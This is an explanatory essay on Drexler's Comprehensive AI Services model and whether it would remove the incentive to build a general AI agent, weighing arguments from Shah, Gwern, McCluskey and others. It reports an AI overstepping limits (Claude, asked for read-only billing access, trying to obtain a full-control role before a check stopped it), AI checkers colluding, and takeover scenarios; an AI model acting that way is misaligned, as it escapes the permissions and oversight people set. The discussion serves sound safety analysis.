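# Would Comprehensive AI Services Remove the Incentive to Build a General AI Agent?

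## The question and the terms it turns on

Comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, is a model of how artificial intelligence might come to equal and then exceed human ability at every kind of task. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, developed it at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Earlier writing on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) mostly pictured a single system with its own goals, planning and acting in the world. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a growing number of separate systems, each doing a limited job for someone. If these systems could eventually do every job, there would be little practical reason to build the single system, and people could have the benefits of very capable AI without the danger they feared most.

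Critics accept much of this argument but doubt its conclusion. They reply that somebody would still have strong reasons to build a single general system, and that one such system with the wrong goals might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Part of the disagreement is about technology and markets, but a surprising amount is about what people mean by "service", "agent" and "AGI".

### Services, and what makes them comprehensive

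The usual definition of a service comes from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in an online summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. Shah defines a service as an AI system that produces a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources and bounded time. The client may be a person or another program.

Drexler's standard example is machine translation. The system takes text in one language, produces text in another, and is then finished. A really good translator would need to know an enormous amount, because a match report, a chemistry textbook and a history of philosophy each call for different knowledge, and Drexler expects developers to keep adding more. The added knowledge doesn't widen the task. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and that would stay true if it became far more intelligent than any human translator. The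 definition limits the task but sets no limit on the knowledge or intelligence used to perform it.

This matters for safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a wide range of long-term goals would give a system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources, which help with almost any goal. A system whose goal is limited to the current sentence does not have these reasons.

Services can also act. Shah counts agents that learn by trial and error in separate episodes as services, and Drexler includes the planning and steering of a self-driving car. The term "service" is therefore broader than "tool AI", which refers to AI that informs or assists people who then decide and act themselves.

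Any fixed catalogue of services has gaps, so Drexler includes the development of new services in the catalogue. When no existing service covers a task, a development service trains a new system for it or combines existing ones. In Shah's example, the development service could not edit genomes, but it could create a service that learns how. Drexler divides development into ordinary steps, such as interpreting a request, suggesting an implementation, testing it and monitoring it in use, each of which can also be a bounded task. This makes the collection as a whole general even though no single service is.

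In a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) serves the same purpose as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). Drexler used a different word to avoid implying an agent, which is what people generally mean when they say AGI.

If "comprehensive" means "general", then nobody can object that an agent could do something the services could not. Drexler says that anyone who makes this objection has either misunderstood the model or thinks it unfeasible. The definition is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that a real collection of services would be comprehensive. Such a collection might never become comprehensive, or might do so only at a worse price or quality than a single system, and the critics have these possibilities in mind.

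### The agent that nobody is supposed to need

Drexler's "AGI agent" is a single, opaque system that modifies itself, contains its own machinery for developing new abilities, and pursues goals out in the world. Shah's gloss is narrower still. Shah took Drexler to mean a system trained as a whole toward one long-term goal, so that all of its intelligence serves that goal. (Training one system on the final result, instead of assembling it from separately designed parts, goes by the name of end-to-end training.)

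Wei Dai, who has long written about AI safety, asked in the comments under Shah's summary why someone could not connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, and give both access to the internet. Shah thought Drexler would not call the result an AGI agent, because the combination had not been trained as a whole and its aim would depend on what people asked the planner to do. Shah conceded that others, including Dai, use "AGI" more broadly, and that the arrangement did not clearly solve any major problem. Its main advantage was that people could inspect the plan before it was carried out.

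Dai's example shows why the narrow definition is poorly suited to judging the dispute. Arguing that nobody needs an opaque machine that rewrites itself is easier, but it doesn't address concerns about Dai's assembly of parts. The critics are worried about what is better called a "general agent", a single system that can take on nearly any cognitive task and pursues open-ended goals on its own, even if it doesn't rewrite itself and its parts are visible.

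Drexler does not oppose agents as such, and he counts an agent with a stable, limited task as one kind of service. He also admits that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, so the boundary is a matter of degree even on the most favourable reading.

### An incentive and an accident

The dispute is about the incentive to build a general agent. Hardly anyone wants an unfriendly AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human interests, but a general agent may turn out unfriendly by accident, usually because its builders failed to give it the goals they intended. In Dai's example, someone who wants a cure for cancer asks a planner for one, and it returns a plan that involves human extinction.

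Shah read Drexler as arguing only against accidents of this kind, not against deliberate misuse. People could still try to seize power with services alone, and Drexler's own list of risks includes services in the hands of bad actors. Drexler also mentions, but leaves open, a case between accident and malice, in which a person builds a highly adaptive agent to make money without limit. The builder intends no harm, and the agent may have exactly the goal the builder intended, but the result could still harm everyone else.

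The dispute is stated most clearly in an exchange under the same summary. A commenter, Donald Hobson, granted that large neural networks with millions of training examples could automate much work, including delivering letters by robot. But Hobson thought this form of AI was too limited because it learns by making small improvements to what already works, while a person can sometimes see that a good plan must exist, find it and carry it out the first time. Hobson's ideal case was AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect agent, which would play perfect chess given only the rules. Hobson concluded that "there are still large incentives to make AGI" and that services could not protect anyone from an unfriendly AGI.

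Shah answered that this "definitely seems like the crux for many people." A crux is a point that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Shah was "quite unsure" but found it plausible that services could do most things, leaving no very large incentive to build a general agent, especially if the factored cognition hypothesis holds. Under that hypothesis, hard thinking can be split into small tasks that separate workers can do without seeing the whole. Shah also rejected part of Hobson's premise, replying that nobody knows how to build anything like AIXI and that automated research might well find entirely new algorithms for services to use.

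In the summary, Shah expected services to come first, but also expected a single integrated agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could make one. Shah therefore leaned against Drexler on a related question. The reply to Hobson admitted that the question here was open, and it would be wrong to read it as advocacy for Drexler's view.

### Lower, remove, protect

Hobson's conclusion joins a point about incentives to a point about protection, and discussions of CAIS slide easily from one to the other. There are three separate claims in play:

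- Services lower the incentive to build a general agent.
- Services remove that incentive for everyone who could build one.
- Services protect the world if someone builds a general agent anyway.

Both claims about incentives depend on incremental value, which is what a general agent would be worth to its builder beyond what services already provide. The incentive falls only if this value is small for the typical builder, and disappears only if the value is too small to motivate even the keenest builder, who may not care about money.

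Drexler argues that comprehensive AI services would reduce the incentive to build AGI agents, but he doesn't claim they would remove it. He writes that the practical incentives "appear surprisingly weak". In the same report, he lists scientific curiosity and long-standing aspirations among the motives for building AGI agents, and judges it likely that someone will build AGI unless others actively prevent it.

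Services that can develop any AI system can also help develop a general agent, so they lower the cost of building one as well as its value. Drexler acknowledges this too. If the cost falls by more than the value, the net incentive to build an agent grows, and the definitions don't rule that out.

Protection is a separate claim, because it could hold even if the incentive to build an agent stayed large. Drexler hopes that very capable security services would already be operating when the first dangerous agent appeared. Dai doubted that there would be any interval between the services and the first agent, since someone could assemble an agent as soon as the parts existed. If Dai is right, even a weak incentive matters, because a single builder could create a dangerous agent.

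### Three properties under one name

In the January 2026 Import AI newsletter *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praised Drexler for having sensed, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as a set of services rather than as an inscrutable, independent agent. Eight months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said the model probably marked the onset of AGI. Both claims can be right, because "AGI" combines three properties that can occur separately: breadth of ability, freedom to act without review, and open-ended goals.

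OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," as quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026). This definition includes breadth and considerable autonomy but does not mention open-ended goals. At the launch, an OpenAI researcher expected people to hand over more complex work while still directing it at a higher level. A system could meet this definition of AGI and also be a service in Drexler's sense.

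Researchers who classify AI agents also separate these properties. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade agents separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without outside direction or control, so a driverless taxi can be highly autonomous even though it can only drive. Goal complexity is related to open-endedness but differs from it, since planning a wedding has hundreds of parts but ends on a set date. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, contrasts an earlier scheme that sorted systems into narrow and general with the five levels of generality that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer. On a scale like theirs, there may be no single date when a general system arrives.

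Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and related computer work, shows that a system can have some of these properties without having them all. Its breadth comes from its foundation model, a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Adobe uses Claude Code to keep pricing and promotional pages accurate in more than 30 languages, and the robotics company Nuro leaves it running research experiments overnight. It also has much of the freedom to act on its own. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users on most subscription plans no longer approve each action unless they choose to. An automated check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

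The automated check replaced a human review that was less rigorous than it sounds. Users had been approving 97% of requests. When Anthropic slipped a plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, the testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, but the gap is large.

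People set each of Claude Code's goals. Engineers at Adobe and Nuro, for example, ask for a piece of work and review the result. Such a system can still do damage without an open-ended goal if it chooses a bad way to reach a small one. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and it tried to get a role with full control of the account before a check stopped it. Who sets the goals is also separate from how long the tasks are. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes half the time. That horizon can grow from minutes to days while people still assign every task.

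The boundary is hardest to place for agents that never finish. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains how to make an agent that wakes when a message arrives or a timer runs out, does a piece of work, saves its notes and goes back to sleep, repeating this indefinitely. Each run fits the definition of a service, but whether the whole series amounts to an open-ended goal depends on the standing instruction. An agent told to "file every invoice that comes in" does a clerk's job, while one told to "make this business grow" comes close to Drexler's money-maximiser, even though it can be built entirely from bounded runs.

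Whether AI services remove the incentive to build AGI depends on which property "AGI" refers to. Companies still have an incentive to build broad systems, which they now sell, often as services. There is also still demand for systems that act without step-by-step approval. Drexler's argument is strongest against building systems with open-ended goals. If a broad system already works for hours on whatever task it is given, what would a builder gain by no longer assigning its tasks?

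## The case that services could meet most demand

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that someone who built a general agent would gain very little. He disputes both reasons people had given for expecting such agents: that self-improving AI might almost unavoidably turn into one, and that one might be so valuable that nobody could resist building it.

### From single tasks to general ability

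The argument starts from the premise that buyers care about what an AI system does, how reliably it does it, and how much time, money and effort it takes to get. Drexler thinks military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare all create demand for results, but not for a machine with open-ended aims of its own.

People want many different results from AI, but no single result requires every ability an AI system could have. A system that drives cars doesn't need to compose symphonies. Meeting the full range of demand requires adding abilities as new requests come in, which is what the development services do. AI systems can take over the steps of that work one at a time. Once they perform every step, customers can get any ability they ask for, so general capability exists before anyone has built a general agent.

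To learn organic chemistry and then tennis, an agent would have to do internally everything that the development services do openly. Drexler finds it hard to see the benefit of combining all of this in one system. He also argues that if a breakthrough made the agent easy to build, people who build services could use the same breakthrough.

That reply works well against claims about what only an agent could do, but it is weaker against claims about cost, because a breakthrough can help one design more than another. For example, a method that works best when a single model learns everything together would favour that model over separate services.

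Drexler argues that services could also offer the convenience of a single agent, because coordination is itself a task that a service can perform. Few customers want to choose among thousands of services, but one service can take a request in ordinary language, find the other services the job needs and return the result. In his 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described a personal version that learns what its user wants, checks what other people are likely to object to, and carries out plans within the law. If a plan would have large effects, the service offers the user options before it acts.

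A coordinating service deals with the complaint about convenience, but as it improves, customers find it harder to tell apart from a general agent. They don't see the remaining differences, which are that people still set the goals and engineers can still examine the parts.

### Improvement without a self

Drexler thinks automated research is enough for rapid progress in AI. If he is right, people who want rapid progress would not need to build a machine that rewrites its own code, which was for decades the standard picture of how AI would become superintelligent.

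In AI research today, researchers discover general methods, engineers turn them into components, and developers combine and train the components for particular uses. Tools can speed up this work, and some of them are AI systems that the research itself improves. For example, a better system for designing neural networks produces better networks, some of which go into the next generation of tools. Each round yields more progress per hour of human work, although no system in the loop modifies itself. Drexler expects people to move gradually from technical work to describing tasks and judging results.

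In 2018 Drexler could point to AI systems that designed neural networks better than human specialists did. A senior person at DeepMind had told him that choosing the settings that govern training would require human judgement, but DeepMind then published a method that did this better than people. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* (Drexler, 2025), an essay from his newsletter *AI Prospects*, gives an older example. People who built neural networks once had to work out the mathematics for adjusting a network during training by hand for each family of models. When software took over this work, far more people could build networks. Drexler writes that removing one such bottleneck brings a modest gain, but that removing all of them would amount to a revolution.

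Drexler also argues that developers would have an excellent automated researcher before they had a dangerous agent. In the scenario that people fear, an AI system first becomes good at improving AI, and only later understands the world well enough to plan a takeover. Developers could use the automated researcher on their existing projects, where they can see and test what it produces, and Drexler sees no compelling reason to seal the process inside a box. Supervision wouldn't slow them down much either. Basic research produces algorithms and building blocks, which don't act on the world directly, so people need to intervene less often than with a finished application.

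If this is right, wanting faster progress gives nobody a reason to build a self-improving agent. It is less clear how the research loop would behave with very few people in it. Drexler warns that tightly connected research systems could begin to act like unsafe agents without anyone intending it, and he wants safety researchers to find out which combinations do so.

### Fast decisions and slow ones

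Competition might still push people to let AI systems choose their goals. Drexler accepts part of this. He calls decisions tactical when speed is critical, as in steering a vehicle, launching a defensive missile or trading shares in fractions of a second. Someone who makes these decisions personally may lose to a rival who delegates them to AI, so Drexler expects AI systems to take them over.

Strategic decisions guide action over a long period, and their quality matters more than their speed. An organisation that spends another day on one usually loses little. It can also use AI judgement and still make the choice itself, because a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options. Drexler's example of a strategy made slowly but carried out quickly is American nuclear planning, in which officials have spent decades revising plans for an overwhelming counterstrike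 at short notice.

In the 2018 talk, Drexler imagined military leaders using superintelligent planning services. They could ask for several good plans, each striking a different balance between the effect on enemy forces, civilian deaths and international opinion. A system that chose the plan alone would have to guess how much the leaders cared about each of these, so asking them gives a better result, and it is also safer. Drexler adds that people at the top of organisations don't want to give up power, and probably won't unless someone forces them out.

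This case depends heavily on strategic decisions staying slow. Drexler thinks events will rarely call for a wholly new strategy at superhuman speed. If one did, he suggests, a leader could quickly choose from a list of options by instinct, or could have approved a flexible strategy in advance. But choosing by instinct from a list that an AI system wrote gives the leader little control, and users of Claude Code were approving nearly all of its requests even without an emergency. If rival AI systems speed up events, more decisions will also become tactical by Drexler's definition.

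People may delegate for reasons unrelated to rivals. In the same issue of Import AI that praised Drexler's foresight, Clark admitted feeling guilty about playing with a toddler without first giving an AI system work to do. Clark planned to build "lieutenant agents" to hand out tasks overnight, and expected future agents to work from an increasingly general impression of Clark's personality and goals. Choosing tasks takes attention, and Clark was running short of it. Drexler's point about power fits generals and chief executives, who guard their authority, better than it fits the many people who would be glad to have fewer decisions to make.

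### Why separate parts might be better products

Drexler thinks bounded parts also have the advantages of ordinary good engineering. Developers can test a vision system or a language component separately, in many settings, then reuse it in the next product. When something goes wrong, they can find the part that failed. Testing the same component inside a general agent is harder, because an agent with its own goals may have a reason to deceive the testers.

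Competition should make each service focus more narrowly on its task. A developer who improves a bounded service tries to get the same result with less time and computation, so anything the system does outside its task is waste. Drexler jokes that a well-optimised component would have no time to daydream about world domination. He admits that market pressure can also make services worse for users, because developers who compete for attention may produce something addictive or untrue.

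Using separate services makes independent checks possible. Engineers of complicated systems often compare rival proposals, send them out for review and ask a hostile team to look for weaknesses. Separate services are also easier to monitor, because one has to request help from another. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally request help with preparing and delivering food, but a request for help with making neurotoxins to put in food could set off an alarm.

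AI systems that are meant to check one another might collude instead. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) republishes Drexler's 2019 list of conditions that make collusion easier, including a small number of systems, free communication, and similar histories and objectives. A large number of systems, limited communication and diversity make it harder. Drexler thinks practical designs will tend towards diversity, because someone who wants reliable answers will naturally use several different systems to propose and criticise them.

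Cost may favor using copies of one model instead. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) list an advantage of AI collectives: their members may be copies of a single base model, which makes them less likely to work at cross purposes. Drexler lists much the same similarity as an aid to collusion. A reviewer that is a copy of the system it reviews costs little to set up, but it may share that system's blind spots.

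### A drug programme run as services

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares used cancer research to show why broad goals are dangerous. A superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that medical research consists of many different jobs, and that he could hardly imagine developers training one generic system to do them all as a single task. Scientists, project managers, reviewers, regulators, doctors and patients each have their own part. AI systems could do or support much of this work without anyone having to define human welfare for a machine.

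Drexler returned to the subject in a 2023 essay on AI for large projects, which mentions developing a drug as a good case for separate roles. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* names the roles as proposing plans, choosing between them, carrying them out and overseeing the work. Suppose that a company wants a treatment for a liver disease. It might divide the programme like this:

| Stage | What the services do | What people decide |
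|---|---|---|
| Goal | Summarise research on the disease and existing treatments | Which disease to work on, what to spend and how much risk to accept |
| Proposals | Draft rival research programmes and look for flaws in them | Which programme to fund |
| Laboratory work | Design molecules, predict side effects, plan experiments and analyse results, each within a budget and a deadline | Whether the results justify tests on animals and then on people |
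| Clinical trials | Draft trial plans and watch the data for signs of harm | Whether to start, continue or stop a trial, and, for each patient, whether to join |
| Oversight | Compare spending and results with the plan and report problems | Whether to revise the programme or end it |
| Treatment | Explain the likely benefits and risks for a particular patient | Whether to use the drug |

Parts of such a programme already exist. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) describes Biomni, a system from a Stanford research group in which a language model coordinates 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

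A general agent could avoid the handovers in this arrangement. It might also apply a hunch from the laboratory in the trial without having to explain it to another system. Drexler thinks that merging planning, decisions, work and auditing into one opaque process would have significant drawbacks and would not really make the system simpler. His case is strong for drugs, because law and institutional rules already require human oversight of experiments and treatment, and a general agent would also have to wait for approval.

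Medicine suits the argument unusually well, though, because it is slow and heavily regulated, and many organisations already share the work. A trading firm faces fewer outside checks and a criminal group ignores them, so the handovers may burden both without a matching benefit.

### What language models changed

Later developments have weakened one of Drexler's supporting arguments. In the 2018 talk, he doubted that it was coherent to train one system on everything in the world towards a single objective. He asked what reward would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the movements of tennis-playing robots. Developers have since found that predicting the next piece of text covers chemistry and Greek rather well. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler acknowledged that training models on everything at once had proved unexpectedly powerful, and wrote that in 2019 he had had no idea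 how strong and general language models could be.

The objective gave these models breadth without a lasting goal, and Drexler's 2023 essay builds on that difference. A prompt gives a language model its goal. The model can produce many different plans, and people discard most of its output. Drexler proposed organising such models into "open agencies", in which some models generate plans, others criticise and compare them to inform the choice, and various agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets. People guide the work through the prompts, the choice of plan, and revisions that follow from monitoring.

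The essay clarifies that dividing the work does not require dividing the ability, so large and very capable models could fill any or all of the roles. A critic could challenge the 2019 report by showing that one general model beats a collection of specialised ones. The same evidence would not undermine the open agency, because it separates roles and one model can fill several of them. But if one model writes a plan, criticises it and reports on its progress, the checks are less independent than the ones Drexler had in mind in 2019.

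He was also uneasy about agents made directly from language models. He called them opaque and unitary, and thought they were perhaps a poor starting point for safe AI. Such agents, including Claude Code, have since become ordinary products. People still assign their tasks, so they don't refute his view of goals, but their opacity has not deterred developers.

### The economics of many models

Drexler still expects specialised models to do much of the work, mainly because of cost. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) multiplied by the amount of training text. For the best results, developers increase the text in proportion to the parameters. The cost of training therefore grows with the square of the model's size:

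training cost ∝ parameters × text ∝ parameters²

A model with 50 billion parameters is a tenth the size of one with 500 billion and costs about a hundredth as much to train. For the price of the large model, a developer could train a hundred of the smaller ones, which would have 5 trillion parameters in total, ten times as many as the large model. Once in use, the smaller models would do about ten times as much work per dollar.

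Each small model needs a tenth as much text as the large model, so a hundred of them need ten times as much in total. If they are all to know different things, someone has to find or create that text. Drexler's comparison counts only computing, but he acknowledges other difficulties. Specialised models need experts to choose the subject, prepare the data and judge the results, and the work of coordinating many models has often cancelled out the benefit. Enlarging a general model was easier. Drexler expected AI assistants to lower these barriers, so that cardiologists could build cardiology models with little outside help, while large general models specialised in coordination.

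Tomašev and colleagues describe "patchwork AGI", general ability that arises from a network of agents, none of which is general alone. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might coordinate the work while others search for company filings, extract the figures and calculate trends. They credit Drexler with an early version of the idea, and their own argument for it is based on what buyers choose. The most advanced models are too expensive for most tasks, and businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the advanced models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still cost slightly less. Demand would then support many kinds of agents, and developers would focus on systems that send each job to the right one.

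How quickly such a network grows depends on transaction costs, here the trouble and expense of deploying and connecting agents. Common technical standards reduce them. The network will remain sparse if these costs stay high, but it could grow faster than the safety measures around it if they fall almost to zero. Tomašev and colleagues also expect productivity gains to be delayed, as they were after the arrival of electricity and computers, when businesses spent heavily on reorganising and measured productivity dipped before it rose.

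Their case rested partly on the weakness of individual models in 2025, when most had time horizons of less than three hours on software tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. Single systems have also become better at combining skills. Clark had tried for years to get Claude to build a search tool for the Import AI archive. In January 2026 it collected the articles, installed the software, built the search system and added a graphical interface in under an hour. The year before, it could do such things separately but could not combine them.

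As single models improve, fewer jobs will need several agents to make up for the models' weaknesses. The argument from price holds up better, since using a very capable model on an easy job can still waste money. But price is only a reason to choose cheap systems, and those could also have open-ended goals.

Tomašev and colleagues are also less reassuring than Drexler. They think a network could become generally intelligent without anyone noticing at first, perhaps after someone introduces a better coordinating system. The network might act as a group with motives that none of its members has, much as a corporation can. In one of their scenarios, the AI collective sets the objectives and gives people narrow jobs, which reverses Drexler's arrangement. If that is possible, demand for services could produce a general agent even though nobody had an incentive to build one.

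### What Drexler concedes

Drexler did not expect his argument to stop everyone from building AGI. People would still pursue it out of curiosity and long-held ambition, and comprehensive services would make it easier to build. Because there is no clear boundary between services and agents, some builders might also reach AGI gradually. Drexler describes AGI as a possible branch off the path towards comprehensive services.

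These concessions affect who is likely to build an agent. While building one is very difficult, only wealthy organisations can attempt it, and they have the most reason to care whether services would be more profitable. Once services have made it easy, an enthusiast with no interest in profit can attempt it too. The practical incentives Drexler describes would not deter that person, so he relies on the hope that strong defensive services will already exist.

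Drexler's later essays focus more on what people could do than on what they will do. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (Drexler, 2026) describes itself as an analysis of options and allows that unified agents "may be developed". Drexler accepts there that a system with persistent, unbounded goals would tend to gather resources and protect itself. He argues that such goals come from design choices and that developers can build highly capable systems without them. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he wrote that he couldn't fathom why anyone thought it necessary to build the single agent when open systems offered "equal practical value and lower risk". His critics mostly accept that the risk is lower but doubt that the value is equal.

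## The case that a strong incentive to build a general agent remains

The claim that people would build agents anyway is older than Drexler's report. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested that very advanced AI could be tool AI, like Google Maps, which shows a route but leaves the driving to a person. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that people would still want agents, because a system that acts on its own makes more money for its owner and becomes more intelligent than one that only gives advice.

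### What it costs to keep a person in the process

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show how little a computer gains when only part of its work speeds up. Suppose that a fraction p of a process becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before. Then:

speedup of the whole process = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if s is infinite, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

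Suppose a process takes ten hours, one of which a person spends reviewing the result. If AI makes the other nine hours of work 100 times faster, that work takes 5.4 minutes. The whole process is then about 9 times faster if the person still reviews the result, and about 111 times faster if no one does.

| Situation | Time with the reviewer | Time without | Gain from removing the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
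| Before AI | 10 hours | 9 hours | 1.1 times faster |
| AI does the other work 100 times faster | 65.4 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 12 times faster |
| AI also helps the reviewer work 10 times faster | 11.4 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 2.1 times faster |

The reviewer still takes an hour, but because the services have become faster, that hour has grown from 10% of the process to 92%. Removing the reviewer used to save a tenth of the time, and now it makes the process twelve times faster. This is awkward for Drexler's argument, because better services strengthen the incentive to remove the reviewer.

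Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells shares within fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the firm's speed. Profitable firms therefore keep few people in the process. When the software at one such firm, Knight Capital, went wrong, people struggled to understand the problem before the losses mounted, which did not surprise Gwern.

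The arithmetic is right, but how much it matters depends on the buyer. Removing the reviewer saves one hour whether or not the other work has sped up. Someone waiting for a single building permit may not care about that hour. The twelvefold figure matters to a firm that repeats the process all day or has to finish before a rival. Services can also speed up the review, as the last row of the table shows, but a reviewer who spends six minutes on an hour's reading is trusting the AI for most of it.

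Amdahl's law also assumes that each step waits for the one before. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives an example in which producing a candidate design takes 20% of the time. Making that step 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster. The paper adds that real projects don't run one step at a time, so the result depends on which tasks hold up others and on when people are available. A team can often review one piece of work while AI produces the next.

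*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to human effort. It treats the unfamiliar part of a task, which needs human thought, as the step that doesn't speed up. If that is right, people stay in the process because AI can't yet do their part, and only someone who can do without their judgement would gain from removing them.

Software development provides an example. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes how a team built a product without writing any code by hand. According to ZenML's *Harness Engineering*, a software company's summary of the project, human review became the main bottleneck once each engineer was handling three to five sets of changes a day, so the team built a system to automate reviews. The engineers handed off much of the checking, but they still chose what to build, broke larger goals into pieces and gave the pieces to the agents.

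Amdahl's law gives people a reason to stop approving each step, but a service can already act without approval. The law favours open-ended goals only when choosing the next goal has become the slow step. That could happen. If a person needs an hour to think of a task that AI finishes in five minutes, the person is the bottleneck again.

### Traders and chess players

Besides speed, Gwern's economic case includes human error. He argues that people make mistakes, and that they lose the skill to catch a machine's mistakes when it does most of the work, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation. He adds that nobody wants advice for its own sake. A driver wants to arrive, and an investor wants "a money pump spitting cash at us" more than an excellent tip on a share. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but thinks there will always be pressure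 to make it.

The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey, who had found much of Drexler's model convincing, tested it against Gwern's trading example. He agreed that people are too slow to take part in high-frequency trading. But a trading system doesn't have to learn or plan while it trades. People and AI can do all the learning and settle the strategy beforehand, when there is time to think. They can also build the system to respond only to patterns in numbers, regardless of what the numbers refer to, or give it a goal that extends no further than the next number it produces. A separate process can work on improving it. McCluskey expected that these designs would usually bring the same benefits as an AI told to maximise returns over a long period.

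This is a good answer for one of the fastest markets, where the case for an agent ought to be strongest. But it depends on each strategy staying useful until people have prepared the next one. If rival systems learned to exploit a fixed strategy within minutes, a firm would be under pressure to let its own system learn and plan during trading.

Chess offers less support for Drexler's view. In "advanced chess", a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level were leaving most of the play to the computer but still adding a great deal by choosing among the moves it suggested. Gwern writes that from about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made an error, sometimes as small as clicking on the wrong square. The human contribution has since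 shrunk largely to preparing openings before the game.

McCluskey accepted this history. Teams of humans and computers, which resemble Drexler's arrangement fairly well, were the best players for about a decade, and then the human became mostly a liability. The humans on those teams were trying to choose good moves rather than keep the computer's aims in line with their own, but McCluskey thought the same pressure to remove humans would apply to that second task. He expected people to make enough mistakes in correcting individual decisions that others would want to hand those decisions to an AI that seemed trustworthy.

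Neither of them draws out a limit of the comparison, which is that chess has a fixed goal and the computers never gained any freedom to choose another. People lost their role in selecting moves, as one would expect from Amdahl's law and human error, but the computer remained a system with one bounded task.

### Acting in order to learn

Gwern's second, more unusual argument is that being able to act makes a system more intelligent, even if its owner only wants answers from it.

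The simplest case is a system that can choose what to learn from. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat needs more pictures of cats, and it will improve faster if it can select them than if it takes whatever arrives. The advantage can be large, as in the task of finding the point on a line where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". If the examples fall at random, a system needs roughly 1/ε of them to get within a fraction ε of the line's length, or about 100 to get within 1%. If it can choose each example, it can test the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. That takes about log₂(1/ε) examples, or about seven for the same 1%.

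Actions can help in other ways. A network can choose which part of an input to examine closely and how long to keep computing. An automated process can choose the training settings or design the network. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so its movements provide little data about gripping, while an arm that uses its current best estimate and adjusts after each attempt can improve. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was first trained to predict human players' moves. Self-play then raised it from professional to superhuman strength, partly by exposing it to positions that never occurred in the human games.

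Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to do nothing except communicate, and it performs better whenever other actions help.

He attaches two conditions: the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and it must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Meeting them costs money, and he accepts elsewhere in the essay that such agents are harder to build and can need much more computing to train. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while a buyer compares two actual products and their prices. It also allows the two to perform equally well, which would give nobody a reason to switch. Finally, it considers only performance and leaves out trust. An owner who wants an agent only to advise must trust it not to act,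 whereas a tool with no means of acting provides by design an assurance that some owners would pay for.

A more serious difficulty is that Drexler's services can act, unlike Karnofsky's tools. A collection of services can include every tool as well as many systems that act, so the proof doesn't show that a general agent has an advantage over it. Most of Gwern's examples are bounded jobs. Drexler expects development services to choose training images and design networks, and neither job requires a lasting goal. Some later writers use "tool" in a sense that avoids the problem. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* (2025) counts a bot that bids in auctions as Tool AI even though it acts alone, because it is neither general nor very capable.

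One of Gwern's examples does weaken the case for services somewhat. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a person would watch with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations. A lead author of the work called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, and explained that "we can really lead the users toward a different state". The new system still only recommends videos, but YouTube gained by having it optimize for a later result, which was a change in the users. Optimizing for longer-term results can therefore be profitable even within a narrow task.

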